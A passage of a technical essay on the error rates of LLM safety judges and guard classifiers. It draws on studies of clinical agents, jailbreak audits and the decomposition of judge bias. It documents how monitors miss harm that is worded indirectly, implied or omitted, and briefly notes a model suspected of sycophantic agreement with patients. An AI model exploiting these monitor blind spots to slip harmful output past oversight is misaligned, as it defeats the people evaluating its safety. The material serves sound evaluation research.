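### If the judge is not even-handed

Suppose now that premise 3 fails as well, so that the judge's sensitivity to a kind of failure depends on the model that produced it. The sensitivities then need a subscript for the model, s_mk, and the overall gap has two possible sources. Demographers have long faced a similar problem. One country may have a higher death rate than another because its population is older, or because people of the same age die at a higher rate, or both. In 1955 the sociologist Evelyn Kitagawa published a method for dividing the difference into these parts. Oaxaca and Sierminska (2025), in *Oaxaca-Blinder meets Kitagawa*, restate it in a form that carries over directly to a judge:

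Se_A − Se_B = Σ_k (w_Ak − w_Bk) × (s_Ak + s_Bk)/2 + Σ_k (w_Ak + w_Bk)/2 × (s_Ak − s_Bk)

Multiplying out the brackets confirms that the two sides are equal. The first sum, the part due to mix, is the gap that would appear if the judge applied the average of the two sets of sensitivities to both models. The second sum, the part due to source preference, is the gap that would appear if both models had the average of the two failure mixes. In the worked example, the first part is 0.5 × 0.95 − 0.5 × 0.40 = 0.275 and the second is zero, so the mix accounts for the whole gap.

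Suppose instead that the judge catches only 20% of B's subtle failures while still catching 40% of A's. It then catches 19 + 42 + 24 = 85 of B's failures, or 42.5%, and the gap in sensitivity grows to 39.5 points. By Kitagawa's formula, 32.5 points of the gap come from the mix of failures and 7 from source preference.

The division is partly a convention. The part due to mix has risen from 27.5 points to 32.5, although neither model's mix has changed, because subtle failures are now harder to catch on average. The effect of the judge's preference also depends on what share of the failures are subtle. A 20-point drop in sensitivity to subtle failures lowers overall sensitivity by 2 points with A's mix, in which a tenth of the failures are subtle, and by 12 points with B's. Kitagawa's method gives 7, the midpoint of the two.

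She also described a version with a third part for the interaction of the two. The US Census Bureau's *Standardization and Decomposition of Rates*, a 1993 manual on these methods, leaves the interaction out on the grounds that this makes the results easier to interpret. Evaluators should probably report the sensitivities for each kind and model next to the decomposition, so that readers can see where a preference lies without depending on one way of averaging. The method needs only these proportions, as Oaxaca and Sierminska note, so readers can redo the calculation without seeing the responses.

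Oaxaca and Sierminska call the second part the "residual", which is a useful name because it contains every difference that the chosen kinds of failure don't capture. Such a difference may or may not be a preference on the judge's part. Suppose the judge is the original, even-handed one, and the evaluator records only whether a failure is blatant. A has 80 failures that are not blatant, and the judge catches 50 of them, or 62.5%. B has 180, and the judge catches 90, or 50%. The judge catches a smaller share of B's because they are subtler than A's, but the formula counts about 8 of the 27.5 points as source preference. Splitting the non-blatant failures into partial and subtle makes this apparent preference disappear.

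## Severity, subtlety and harm category as separate features of a failure

The worked examples divided failures into blatant, partial and subtle ones and assigned the judge a separate sensitivity for each. An evaluator with real responses has to choose which features to sort them by. "Blatant" is a poor category because it suggests both that a failure is serious and that it is easy to see.

Severity is how much harm a response would do if someone acted on it. Harm category is the subject of the harm, such as fraud, violence or medical advice. Subtlety is how little of the harm shows in the material the judge receives. Defined this way, subtlety depends on the material but not on the judge. An answer about a drug may look fine to anyone who reads only the answer, but plainly wrong to anyone who also has the patient's chart.

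Failures also differ in how close they are to the policy line, the point at which an expert applying the evaluator's written policy would start to call a response harmful. When a response is just over the line, a small error in judgment can change its label, much as a small measurement error can change the diagnosis of a patient whose true glucose is barely above the diabetic cut-off. A response can be borderline without being subtle. Two experts can both see that an answer recommends a set of lock picks and still disagree about whether the policy forbids it. With a subtle failure, they would usually agree once one of them pointed out the fault.

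A few invented cases show how the features come apart.

| Failure | Severity | Subtlety | Harm category | Policy line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent medical advice that gives ten times the right dose | High | High, if the judge has no dosing reference | Medical advice | Far over |
| A crude insult to the user | Low | Low | Harassment | Just over |
| Accurate advice on sleeping pills that omits the warning about alcohol | Possibly high | High | Medical advice | Depends on what the policy requires |
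| Complete instructions for making a nerve agent | High | Low | Weapons | Far over |

A judge that reacts to offensive words would catch the insult but miss the overdose, which could kill someone. Every sentence in the response with the missing warning is true, so the judge can catch the omission only by working out what the response should have included.

### Why serious harm need not be easy to see

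In medicine, severe disease is often easier to detect because the disease produces what the test measures, as with the stomach bacteria on the pathologists' slides. The harm a response can cause has no similar link to its wording. A wrong dose can injure a patient, but the only sign of the error in the text may be a misplaced decimal point.

Safety training might reverse the medical pattern by removing the harmful behaviour that is easiest to recognise. Karne (2026), in *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, took 647 harmful requests and wrote three versions of each, with the same intent but worded indirectly, directly or bluntly. Given eight attempts at each version, the open-weight model Gemma-4-31B answered only 12 of the blunt versions at least once, but 340 of the indirect ones. The softer versions could still draw harmful answers. The model refused 344 requests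 when they were blunt but answered them in a softer version, and for 297 of these, two AI graders both rated at least one answer harmful, judged against the original request.

An indirect request can still get an explicit answer, so these figures don't show that the responses were subtle. They do suggest one way models could come to fail differently. If developers train one model to refuse only blunt requests and another to recognise indirect ones too, the models' remaining failures will probably differ in kind as well as in number.

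### Recall is not yet detection

Researchers often test whether a judge's sensitivity depends on the kind of failure by planting faults of known types in good responses and reporting the share of each type that the judge flags. Machine-learning researchers call this share recall, another word for sensitivity. *trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how misleading these figures can be.

In a simulated customer-support desk, a scripted agent handles refund requests correctly. Mohammadi copied these correct runs and planted one fault in each copy, with 50 copies for each of six fault types. A 14-billion-parameter language model then judged each copy from only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four of the fault types left the reply unchanged. In one, the agent paid a refund without first checking that the customer was eligible. The judge could not detect these faults from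 what it was shown, yet it flagged 34% to 76% of them, depending on the type.

The judge flagged the fault-free versions equally often. It tended to flag runs in certain situations, including 13 of 17 correct runs that ended in a full-price refund, but it flagged none of 50 correct runs in which the agent passed the case on because the refund window had closed, the item was non-refundable or the order belonged to someone else. Recall was therefore high for types of fault that could occur only where a refund was due and low for types that could occur anywhere.

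Paired discrimination, written Δ, removes this illusion by comparing each faulty run with its "clean parent", the correct run from which the researcher made it:

Δ = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean parents flagged

Suppose there are 50 such pairs. The judge flags both versions in 20 pairs, only the faulty one in 15, only the clean one in 5, and neither in 10. Its recall is 35/50, or 70%, but Δ is (15 − 5)/50, or 0.20. Like Youden's J, Δ is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose flags have nothing to do with the fault. Unlike J, Δ compares each faulty version with its own clean version, so a judge's tendency to flag refunds cannot inflate it.

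Δ was zero for the four invisible fault types. When the same model could see every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 of these faults and none of 100 clean runs. A smaller model with 8 billion parameters flagged 397 of the 400 runs it judged, which gave it a recall of 99% but a Δ of about −0.01.

To correct a harm rate, an evaluator still needs recall rather than Δ, because a flag raised for the wrong reason counts as much as any other flag. Δ adds evidence about which feature makes recall vary. At the support desk, that feature was the customer's situation. An evaluator who sorted the runs by fault type would have found large differences in recall, but those figures would not apply to a second agent that made the same errors in other situations.

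### Eight kinds of clinical error

*Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (Ghafouri, 2026) applied the paired design to AI agents that look up laboratory results and order drugs and tests in a simulated hospital record system. Ghafouri made 416 faulty copies, each with one clinical error, from 193 runs that had passed two automatic checks. Six open-weight judges assessed the faulty and clean versions separately. The results below are for judges that saw the agent's actions, its reasoning and the hospital records, and were told to check each step. Severity runs from S0, a lapse with no plausible effect on the patient, to S3, which covers permanent harm and death.

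| Planted error | Number | Possible severity | Average recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong patient | 60 | S1–S3 | 98% |
| Dose ten times too high or too low | 18 | S2–S3 | 93% |
| Wrong unit | 60 | S1–S2 | 99% |
| Wrong code for a drug, test or referral | 60 | S1–S3 | 95% |
| Required laboratory check skipped | 38 | S1–S2 | 95% |
| Action reported but never taken | 60 | S1–S3 | 80% |
| Laboratory result ignored | 60 | S0–S3 | 78% |
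| Value misreported | 60 | S1–S2 | 49% |

Paired discrimination was between 0.83 and 0.93 for the errors in the first four rows, and between 0.45 and 0.74 for the missing steps and misused evidence in the last four. Ghafouri had expected missing steps to be easier to catch than wrong values, but in the planned comparison discrimination was 0.22 lower for missing steps (95% confidence interval 0.14 to 0.29). All eight errors belong to one harm category, so sorting failures by category alone would group errors that these judges usually catch with errors they often miss.

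The skipped laboratory check shows why recall needs to be compared with the false-alarm rate on matching clean runs. The judges flagged 95% of these faults, a recall as good as theirs for wrong codes. But Δ was at most 0.74, so they must also have flagged at least a fifth of the matching clean runs, compared with an average of only 6% over all clean runs.

The evidence on severity is much weaker. Δ was 0.16 higher for the 12 S3 faults than for the rest, with an interval of 0.07 to 0.24, and Ghafouri presents this as exploratory. Nine of the 12 were overdoses, and judges catch dose errors well anyway. As a rough check, if the judges had caught the S3 faults at the average rates for their types, they would have flagged about 91% of them, compared with 84% of the other faults. They flagged 94%. Error type therefore accounts for about six of the ten points of difference in recall, and the rest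 comes from only three faults.

The dose errors offer a better comparison, because a dose ten times too high and a dose ten times too low are the same type of mistake and about equally visible. Ghafouri's rules rate the overdoses S3 and the underdoses S2. The six judges gave 54 verdicts on each group. They missed an overdose in four verdicts, all from MedGemma 27B, a medically trained model. The average recall of 93% in the table implies four misses on the underdoses as well. These results show no sign that severity affects detection, though a modest effect could easily go unnoticed with only 18 faults. The severity levels also come from fixed rules that no clinician has reviewed.

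Ghafouri also varied what the judges were given, which separates subtlety from severity more directly. Judges given only the final answer had a Δ of −0.01 on errors that left the answer unchanged, and they flagged 56% of the correct runs. Adding the hospital's records to the list of the agent's actions raised Δ by 0.39 overall and by 0.64 for misreported values. A misreported potassium level would do the patient the same harm whether or not the judge had the records, but the judge can detect the discrepancy only if it has the true value.

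Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found the same with ordinary text. In one example, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and an AI system replied that the passages it had retrieved didn't say. One passage did give a price per square foot. A judge that read only this careful answer passed it all three times, but flagged it when given the passages as well. On a larger set of claims with known labels, access to the source raised the balanced accuracy of three judges from 0.565–0.587 to 0.775–0.795. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity, and 0.5 is chance.

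Some of the judges' mistakes in the hospital study came from where they drew the line between acceptable and unsafe, even though they had noticed the evidence. Ghafouri looked at 40 verdicts of "safe" and found nine whose explanations acknowledged that the agent's value contradicted the record. A clearer policy might help in such cases, but more evidence would not.

These results come from one simulated record system and from single planted errors, many of them in scripted runs. The gaps may be much larger or smaller for stronger judges or for errors that agents make on their own.

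### Harm that is implied or left out

Karne and Balaji (2026), in *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes*, varied subtlety while holding the act and the intended harm constant. They added harmful reasons, such as making a dog sick, to five kitchen tasks for a robot, such as putting cream cheese in a bowl. Each reason had three versions: one implied the harm, one stated it and one announced it outright. Three guards, which are classifiers that screen instructions before a model acts on them, assessed all three versions of 51 reasons, along with harmless controls.

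The guards flagged 92% to 98% of the blunt instructions, 0% to 6% of the implied ones and none of the controls, so general suspicion can't explain these rates. Human annotators labelled 82% of the implied instructions harmful, compared with 10% of the controls, which suggests that most of the gap comes from guard errors rather than ambiguous instructions. The guards' thresholds came from ordinary chat, which might have put them at a disadvantage, so Karne and Balaji reset the thresholds to flag 1% to 3% of harmless robot instructions. A robot still carried out the task with no flag raised in 50% to 90% of the implied-harm runs.

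Karne's larger set of chat requests shows the same trend, with smaller differences. All four text guards flagged more requests as the wording became blunter. The largest increase in flag rate was from about one in seven to more than nine in ten, and the smallest was from about three in five to three in four. Karne also added the average activation shift from indirect to blunt wording to one guard's internal activations, leaving the text unchanged. Among the indirect requests that the target model would answer, this raised the share the guard flagged from 26% to 100%. This is good evidence that explicitness drives that guard's verdicts, rather than some other difference between the versions.

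Both studies concern requests or instructions, so they are stronger evidence for the general claim that classifiers react to explicit wording than for any particular sensitivity for judges of responses.

*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on omissions from judges that read a model's output. It studied clinical notes that AI systems write from recordings of consultations, using 500 pairs of notes that were identical except that one of each pair had a fact removed, added or altered. Its measure, also called paired discrimination, is the share of pairs in which the judge scores the flawed note below the good one, so chance is 0.5 rather than 0. Eight judge designs scored between 0.79 and 0.94 on added or altered facts, but between 0.50 and 0.63 on omissions.

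The judges had the transcript, so they could have found the missing fact. Fox and colleagues argue that the question "is anything missing?" gives a judge nothing specific to check. Different wording and repeated votes helped little. Detection improved when the judge first listed the facts in the transcript and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two such methods still caught only 37% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 6% of complete notes. Omissions were hardest to catch when the same fact remained in another part of the note. The comparison is weaker because the added and altered facts came from an earlier round of construction, although the gap widened slightly when the researchers used only the omissions built by a single method.

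Fox and colleagues also graded each omission by its clinical importance and, separately, by how much of the fact survived elsewhere. Of the 151 omissions they graded critical, 85 removed the fact completely, 44 left a fragment, and 22 left a full restatement. Because serious omissions can differ this much in how much of the fact survives, an evaluator needs both grades to describe them.

### Does the harm category matter in itself?

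Judges perform differently across harm categories, and an audit of safety judges described in the next section also reports this variation. Showing that the category causes the difference is harder, because categories also differ in how openly the harm appears.

*Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (Ghorbanpour and Fraser, 2025) tested three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on social-media sentences. The models recognised explicit harm more reliably than implicit harm in lists of sentences. The study also tested them on single sentences from three datasets, and the table shows the results for Llama-3. The false-positive rates were calculated from the published recall, overall flag rate and share of harmful sentences.

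| Dataset | Harmful sentences that are implicit | Recall | False-positive rate | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 87% | 89% | 60% | 0.29 |
| Offensive language | 34% | 89% | 58% | 0.31 |
| Toxic comments | 35% | 98% | 30% | 0.68 |

Recall was fairly similar across the categories, but the model flagged more than half of the harmless sentences in the hate speech and offensive language datasets. It was less than half as good at telling harmful sentences from harmless ones there as it was with toxic comments. The high share of implicit harm might explain the poor result for hate speech, but it can't explain the one for offensive language, where the share is about the same as in the toxic comments. The subject may affect the results, or the datasets may differ in their labelling or in how provocative their harmless sentences are.

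*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, by Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), compares violence and similar harms with advice in regulated fields such as finance. Six judges assessed the same responses in six languages, and the researchers measured each judge's agreement with itself using Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. For judgments of whether a response was safe, Gemini-2.5-Flash's alpha was 0.80 for the violence group and 0.46 for the advice group, and Gemma-3-27B's was 0.75 and 0.29. Three of the other four judges also agreed with themselves less on the advice group. The fourth can't be compared because it gave every advice response the same verdict.

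This is weaker evidence about sensitivity than it may appear, because there were no expert labels and a judge can be consistently wrong. The model that wrote the responses also refused most of the violent requests, and refusals are easy to judge consistently. When nearly all the verdicts are the same, as they were for much of the advice, alpha can be low even if raw agreement is high. The harm category is worth recording because it is usually known from the prompt, but failures within a category may not be equally easy to catch.

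### Defining subtlety without the judge

The subtlety of a failure should be defined independently of whether the judge missed it. If "subtle" means "missed by the judge", the judge's sensitivity to subtle failures is zero by definition, and no evidence could count against the claim that judges miss subtle failures. Saying that model B's failures are subtler than model A's would then mean only that the judge misses more of them, and this would be true even if the judge missed them because it favours B.

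Such a definition also changes whenever the judge does. Karne retrained one guard on indirect, direct and blunt versions of harmful requests. Its recall on requests that the target model answers rose from 24% to 98%, even though the test requests were as indirect as before, but it also raised more false alarms. A second AI judge is not a reliable measure either, because different judges tend to miss the same things. Of the 21 pairs of monitors Karne tested, 15 missed the same requests more often than they would have if their errors were independent.

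Severity can become circular in the same way. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), which tests AI systems in the role of mental-health counsellor, an AI judge scores the severity of harm from 1 to 5, and a score of 2 or more counts as harmful. Its recall against two experts on 100 dialogues was between 91.5% and 95.2%. But these scores can't be used to test whether the judge misses severe harm, because every failure it misses has a score of 1.

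The remedy is to have people grade severity without reference to any judge's verdict. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), which studies whether AI models repeat doctors' mistakes, includes ratings of this sort. Clinicians graded the potential harm of each mistaken recommendation on a five-level World Health Organization scale from no harm to death. Graders also need a written standard. When Fox and colleagues had two AI models grade the importance of clinical facts without one, Cohen's kappa, another measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.18. With a written rubric and a different pair of models, it was 0.66.

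To measure subtlety, an evaluator can ask experts who have not seen the judge's verdicts to rate how much checking a reader would need to do to notice the harm. Alternatively, the evaluator can time how long the experts take to find it, with some adjustment for the length of the response and the expert's knowledge of the subject. Neither measure is certain to match what is hard for a judge. Fox and colleagues cite a separate study in which physicians caught omissions about as often as other errors, whereas the AI judges did far worse on omissions. An evaluator can detect such a mismatch only by measuring subtlety independently of the judge. Finding one would be a reason to record whether a failure is an omission as well as how subtle experts find it.

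Planted faults need no ratings, because the researcher knows the type of each fault before any judge sees it, but real failures may look different. When Mohammadi let a language model run the support desk, an automatic checker found 13 faulty runs out of 60. In all 13, the agent stopped too early. The judge that checked every step caught 6 of them, although it had caught 44 of 50 planted faults of the same type. The seven it missed ended with a reply that sounded like a resolution, and none of the planted faults did.

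A single type of planted fault can cover very different cases. One of Mohammadi's types was an invented promise added to the agent's reply in one of four wordings. The step-checking judge flagged the promise of a voucher all 8 times, but flagged the other three promises only once in 42 attempts.

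## What studies show about judge error from model to model

Experiments with planted faults show that a judge can catch one kind of failure far more often than another. Because the researchers chose the faults, these experiments can't show whether real models fail differently enough to distort a comparison. Testing that requires running one judge on several models' own responses and checking its verdicts against trusted labels. Studies that do this sometimes find that the judge's error rates differ between models, but none of the studies below establishes whether the models' different mixes of failures explain the difference.

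### Two models, two judges and four subjects

Fiedler tried the corrections described earlier on real answers to MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of multiple-choice exam questions. Two models of similar ability, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, reasoned through questions in mathematics, biology, law and engineering. Two judges, Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B, read the reasoning with the final answer letter removed and decided whether it led to the correct answer. The benchmark's answer key stood in for expert labels. Fiedler used a random third of the questions to estimate the judges' errors and the rest to test the corrections.

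He counts correct answers as the positives. The table converts his results to count wrong answers as the positives, so his "specificity" becomes the sensitivity, the share of wrong answers that the judge rejects. One minus his "sensitivity" becomes the false-positive rate, the share of correct answers that it rejects. Youden's J stays the same.

| Subject | Judge | Sensitivity, Gemma 3 | Sensitivity, Qwen 2.5 | False-positive rate, Gemma 3 | False-positive rate, Qwen 2.5 |
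|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 50.9% | 56.9% | 11.3% | 5.3% |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 76.4% | 75.2% | 12.2% | 8.1% |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 34.8% | 39.5% | 25.4% | 1.2% |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 43.5% | 55.3% | 25.4% | 2.5% |
| Law | Mistral Large | 27.9% | 34.2% | 13.8% | 15.8% |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | 62.4% | 63.7% | 23.2% | 15.0% |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | 63.7% | 79.6% | 29.5% | 35.0% |
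| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | 89.1% | 91.5% | 52.5% | 48.8% |

The most striking results are for biology. With Mistral Large as the judge, J was 0.382 for Qwen and only 0.094 for Gemma, mainly because the judge rejected more of Gemma's correct answers. Counts worked back from the published rates show that it rejected 49 of Gemma's 193 correct answers in the labelled set but only 2 of Qwen's 163. It missed most of the wrong answers from both models, catching 16 of Gemma's 46 and 30 of Qwen's 76, a difference well within chance.

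Gemma was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen on the test questions, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 12.7 points behind. When Fiedler corrected both models using error rates from Qwen's answers, Gemma fell 33.0 points behind, with a 95% interval from 19.4 to 49.3. According to his bias formula, the mismatch in false-positive rates overstates Gemma's error rate by about 48 points, while the mismatch in sensitivity understates it by about 3. Sampling error, magnified by the low J, accounts for the rest of the discrepancy.

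So the judge's error here was mainly marking one model's correct answers as wrong, and only marginally missing failures. This is still good evidence against sharing a calibration across models, but it does little to show that judges miss more of some models' failures.

Labels on each model's own answers helped, but not enough to estimate the gap accurately. With these labels, the Rogan-Gladen correction put Gemma 0.2 points behind Qwen, with an interval from 63.5 points behind to 52.8 ahead. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but too far ahead, at 14 to 15 points. This is probably because Gemma happened to do about 13 points better than Qwen on the labelled questions, and PPI++ relies mostly on the labelled answers when the judge is this poor.

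Fiedler does not test why the judges treated Gemma's correct biology answers so differently. One possible reason is that the prompt asked each judge whether the reasoning was accurate and sufficient, whereas the answer key recorded only whether the letter was right. The study therefore counted a judge as mistaken when it rejected a thin or faulty argument for the right letter. If Gemma gave such arguments more often than Qwen, some of these "false positives" were judges following their instructions. Two judges from different developers also rejected the same share of Gemma's correct answers, 25.4%. That suggests a cause in the answers themselves, though the two judges may not have rejected the same ones.

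Engineering is the better example of missed failures. Mistral Large caught 79.6% of Qwen's wrong answers but only 63.7% of Gemma's, a difference of 15.9 points (95% interval 7.3 to 24.5). It also rejected slightly fewer of Gemma's correct answers, so both differences favoured Gemma. Gemma was actually 1.2 points more accurate than Qwen, but the raw verdicts put its lead at 9.3 points, and the shared correction raised that estimate to 20.8.

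The check Fiedler recommends would not have caught this problem, because the interval for the difference in J between the two models (−0.104, from −0.245 to 0.038) includes zero. Gemma's lower sensitivity and lower false-positive rate partly offset each other in J but shifted the comparison in the same direction.

Gemma 4 31B graded the same engineering answers with almost no gap in sensitivity, catching 89.1% of one model's wrong answers and 91.5% of the other's. Whatever distinguished the two models' wrong answers affected its grading much less. This judge was hardly better overall, because it also rejected about half of the correct answers. Its raw comparison was almost exactly right, at 1.2 points, because it understated both models' accuracy by about the same amount.

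In law, Mistral Large accepted 72.3% of Gemma's answers and 69.8% of Qwen's, when the true accuracies were 33.4% and 30.8%. Both acceptance rates were more than double the true accuracy, yet the raw gap of 2.5 points was almost identical to the true gap of 2.6. Fiedler reasonably attributes this match to luck, since small errors in either direction would have spoiled it.

The table's eight rows contain sixteen comparisons between the models, counting sensitivity and false-positive rate separately. The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero in four of them: the engineering gap in sensitivity, both biology gaps in false-positive rate, and the gap in false-positive rate for Mistral Large in mathematics. If the judges had the same error rates for both models, we would expect less than one such interval on average. Sensitivity was lower for Gemma in seven of the eight rows, but both judges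 read the same answers, so the rows are not independent. The study therefore supports a real difference in error rates, mostly in false positives, for one pair of fairly small models on exam questions, but it does not show whether harm judges behave the same way.

### An audit of responses that a judge had already flagged

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is more relevant here because its judges look for harmful responses. The researchers sent 100 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard safety benchmark, to four models: Gemma-3-1B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-27B and Qwen-3-32B. They sent the requests either unaltered or using one of several attack methods meant to make a model comply. People then graded 6,642 responses on a scale from 1 (clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers graded 2,370 themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272.

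Four judges then assessed the responses. The researchers compared the judges' accuracy on 2,746 of these responses, with equal numbers of harmful and harmless ones for each pairing of model and attack method, so guessing would score 50%. Accuracy varied by model, attack method and harm category, and was often close to chance. For example, when requests were unaltered, one judge correctly classified 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of Gemma-27B's.

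Changing the threshold would not have fixed this. The researchers also calculated the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen harmful response higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. For one judge, this area ranged from 0.48 to 0.64 across attack methods on Llama-3.1-8B's responses, where random scoring would give 0.5.

A fifth judge had chosen the sample behind these alarming-looking results. The researchers ran it on every response first and sent only the ones it flagged to human graders, because most attempts fail and grading thousands of obvious refusals would have used up the budget. This was a sensible way to find disagreements, but it also removed the easy cases.

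To see how much this can matter, suppose models produce 9,000 harmless responses, of which 8,500 are plain refusals and 500 look harmful at first glance. The screening judge flags exactly those 500, so only they enter the sample. A second judge wrongly flags half of the 500 and none of the refusals. Its specificity is 50% in the screened sample but 97% (8,750 of 9,000) over all the harmless responses. Ransohoff and Feinstein worried about studies that made tests look too good by recruiting clear-cut patients, whereas this audit makes judges look too bad by selecting hard cases.

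Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, found very different figures on a less filtered sample of 596 human-labelled responses from the set that HarmBench's developers had used to validate their own classifier. A dedicated safety classifier flagged 97.4% of the harmful responses, and 83.5% of the responses it flagged were harmful. Three general chat models prompted to act as judges caught between 6% and 65% of the harmful responses. The classifier's result is consistent with the audit because the two samples contain different mixes of easy and hard cases, so neither figure is a general measure of safety judges' accuracy.

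The audit also makes an error in describing its sample. It reports 1,437 harmful responses as 78% of the total and 5,205 harmless ones as 22%, but 1,437 of 6,642 is 21.6%, so the percentages are almost certainly swapped. The paper also says that the number of responses falls with each grade from 1 to 5. If so, grades 1 and 2, the harmless ones, must make up at least 40% of the sample, so they can't be 22%. With the percentages corrected, people judged almost four in five of the screening judge's flagged responses to be harmless, which contradicts the paper's description of the sample as "relatively balanced".

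The audit proposes correcting an attack's reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that really are harmful. This removes false positives, which were clearly a serious problem here, but does not correct for failures the judge missed. For single responses, the flag rate multiplied by precision equals the sensitivity multiplied by the harm rate, since both are the share of all responses that are failures the judge caught. In the worked example, models A and B had equal harm rates of 10%, but the corrected rates are 8.2% for A and 5.45% for B. The correction leaves the false gap between them unchanged at 2.75 percentage points.

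The audit's differences between models may come from their different mixes of failures, but the published results can't be used to test this. They give accuracy by model, which combines sensitivity and specificity. Balancing the sample equalised only the numbers of harmful and harmless responses, so one model's harmful responses could still have been mostly partial compliance and another's mostly full compliance. The grades would make it possible to check this, at least among flagged responses.

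The audit's evidence is indirect and mixed. How hard a response is to judge seems to depend partly on the response itself, because the judges tended to fail on the same ones. Three judges with overall accuracies of 51% to 59% scored only 17% to 30% on responses that all the other judges had misclassified. But mistaken human labels would have the same effect, because competent judges would all be marked wrong on the same responses. When the researchers checked 90 of the hired labellers' grades, they agreed on harmful versus harmless 95% of the time, so some labels are probably mistaken.

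However, the judges' scores showed no consistent relationship with the human grades. If judges recognised full compliance much more easily than partial compliance, their scores should rise from grade 3 to grade 5. This is only weak evidence against a simple link between the degree of compliance and detection, because the screening judge had already removed the responses it rated least harmful, and a relationship can easily disappear when only part of the range remains.

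### Safe responses that look harmful

Chouldechova and colleagues describe most clearly how the problem affects safety comparisons. Their example from earlier, in which a judge reports 46% and 60% for two equally vulnerable systems, is hypothetical, so it isn't evidence of how often such mismatches occur.

They do cite a real case, in which another research team found that two judges, one using fixed rules and the other GPT-4, often misread the distinctive way Anthropic's Claude 2.1 behaved safely as harmful. The team noted that such false positives were rare on other models. Ranking models with either judge would therefore have made Claude 2.1 look less safe than it was.

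This is a spectrum effect among harmless responses, comparable to kidney failure raising a blood marker for heart failure. Two such different judges made the same mistake, which suggests that the responses were confusing and makes bias against Claude an unlikely explanation. However, this observation appears in an appendix, without the error rates that would show how much the mistake changed the ranking.

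Chouldechova and colleagues also mention a finding that measured attack success falls as the tested model's output gets longer. They think it plausible that judges' error rates vary with length, though longer responses could also differ in how harmful they are. *Know Thy Judge* (2025) provides more direct evidence that small changes in presentation, which left the harm unchanged, can raise a judge's miss rate by as much as 24 percentage points. A judge's sensitivity could therefore differ between two models that commit the same kinds of failure in the same proportions but write differently.

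Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting judge errors separately for each tested system, which could show how common these mismatches are. They say that studies of attacks on AI models rarely do this. Until more studies do, published cases are a poor guide to how often mismatches occur, because researchers are more likely to write up a judge that fails badly on one model than one that does equally well on all of them.

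### A study in which agreement held steady

In one study, however, the judge's agreement with human experts varied little from model to model. Shen, Wu and Yu (2026), in *Stress-testing medical large language models reveals latent safety pathology beyond benchmark accuracy*, tested seven models on clinical cases, including GPT-5, DeepSeek, Gemini 3 Pro, and small and compressed versions of Qwen3. Claude Opus 4.6 judged the outputs, and two senior clinicians independently scored 48 outputs from each model. Agreement beyond chance (Cohen's kappa) between the judge and the clinicians' consensus was 0.78 to 0.86 for every model on both types of task. The two clinicians agreed with each other only slightly better, at 0.82 to 0.91.

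This result is reassuring. The models differed greatly in ability, so a judge that was much less accurate on some of them should have shown lower agreement on those models. The simplest reading is that a strong judge with good materials can judge very different models with similar accuracy.

The qualification "good materials" matters because the judge had an answer key listing the facts each output should contain and the correct conclusion. With that key, an omitted symptom or a wrong diagnosis is much easier to spot. Judges of harmful responses rarely have anything comparable.

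The sampling also made stable agreement more likely. For each model, Shen and colleagues set out to take equal numbers of outputs from four bands of performance, borrowing from a neighbouring band when one was too small. This was sensible because a random sample from a strong model would have included few poor outputs, but it also pushes the models' samples towards the same mix of good and bad outputs. Even a judge that did much worse on some bands would then show similar overall agreement for every model, as in the earlier example where A and B had the same failure mix. The result is therefore better evidence that the judge treats models alike within a band than that its overall errors would be equal across models in ordinary use.

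Kappa is also a poor measure of whether judge error differs between models, because different error rates can produce the same kappa. Suppose that clinicians find 50 failures among 100 outputs. A judge that flags all 50 and 10 harmless outputs has a sensitivity of 100%, while a judge that flags 40 of the failures and nothing else has a sensitivity of 80%, yet both have a kappa of 0.8. Each kappa was also based on only 24 outputs. For a yes-or-no task with equal numbers of failures and successes, a kappa of 0.8 from 24 cases has a 95% interval of roughly 0.56 to 1, so differences large enough to matter in a close comparison could easily have gone unnoticed.

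### Whether models fail in different ways

The same medical study offers some evidence about the mix of failures in each model. It tested the models on a clean version of each case and on a version made harder in one specific way. In the harder version of 40 cases, the patient described urgent symptoms in everyday language among minor complaints. In the harder version of another 40, the patient's account contradicted the clinical findings. For example, the patient denied any alcohol use when the laboratory results pointed to it. The table shows how many of the harder versions each model got wrong.

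| Model | Wrong with everyday language (of 40) | Wrong with contradictory accounts (of 40) | Contradictions as a share of these errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2 | 11 | 85% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2 | 5 | 71% |
| DeepSeek | 2 | 2 | 50% |
| Qwen3-Max | 2 | 6 | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9 | 14 | 61% |

GPT-5 and DeepSeek made the same number of errors with everyday language, but GPT-5 made many more with contradictory accounts. Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek and Qwen3-Max all correctly judged five of the cases in which GPT-5 abandoned a correct judgment, so those cases weren't hard for every model. Shen and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback made GPT-5 too willing to agree with the patient, though they didn't test this.

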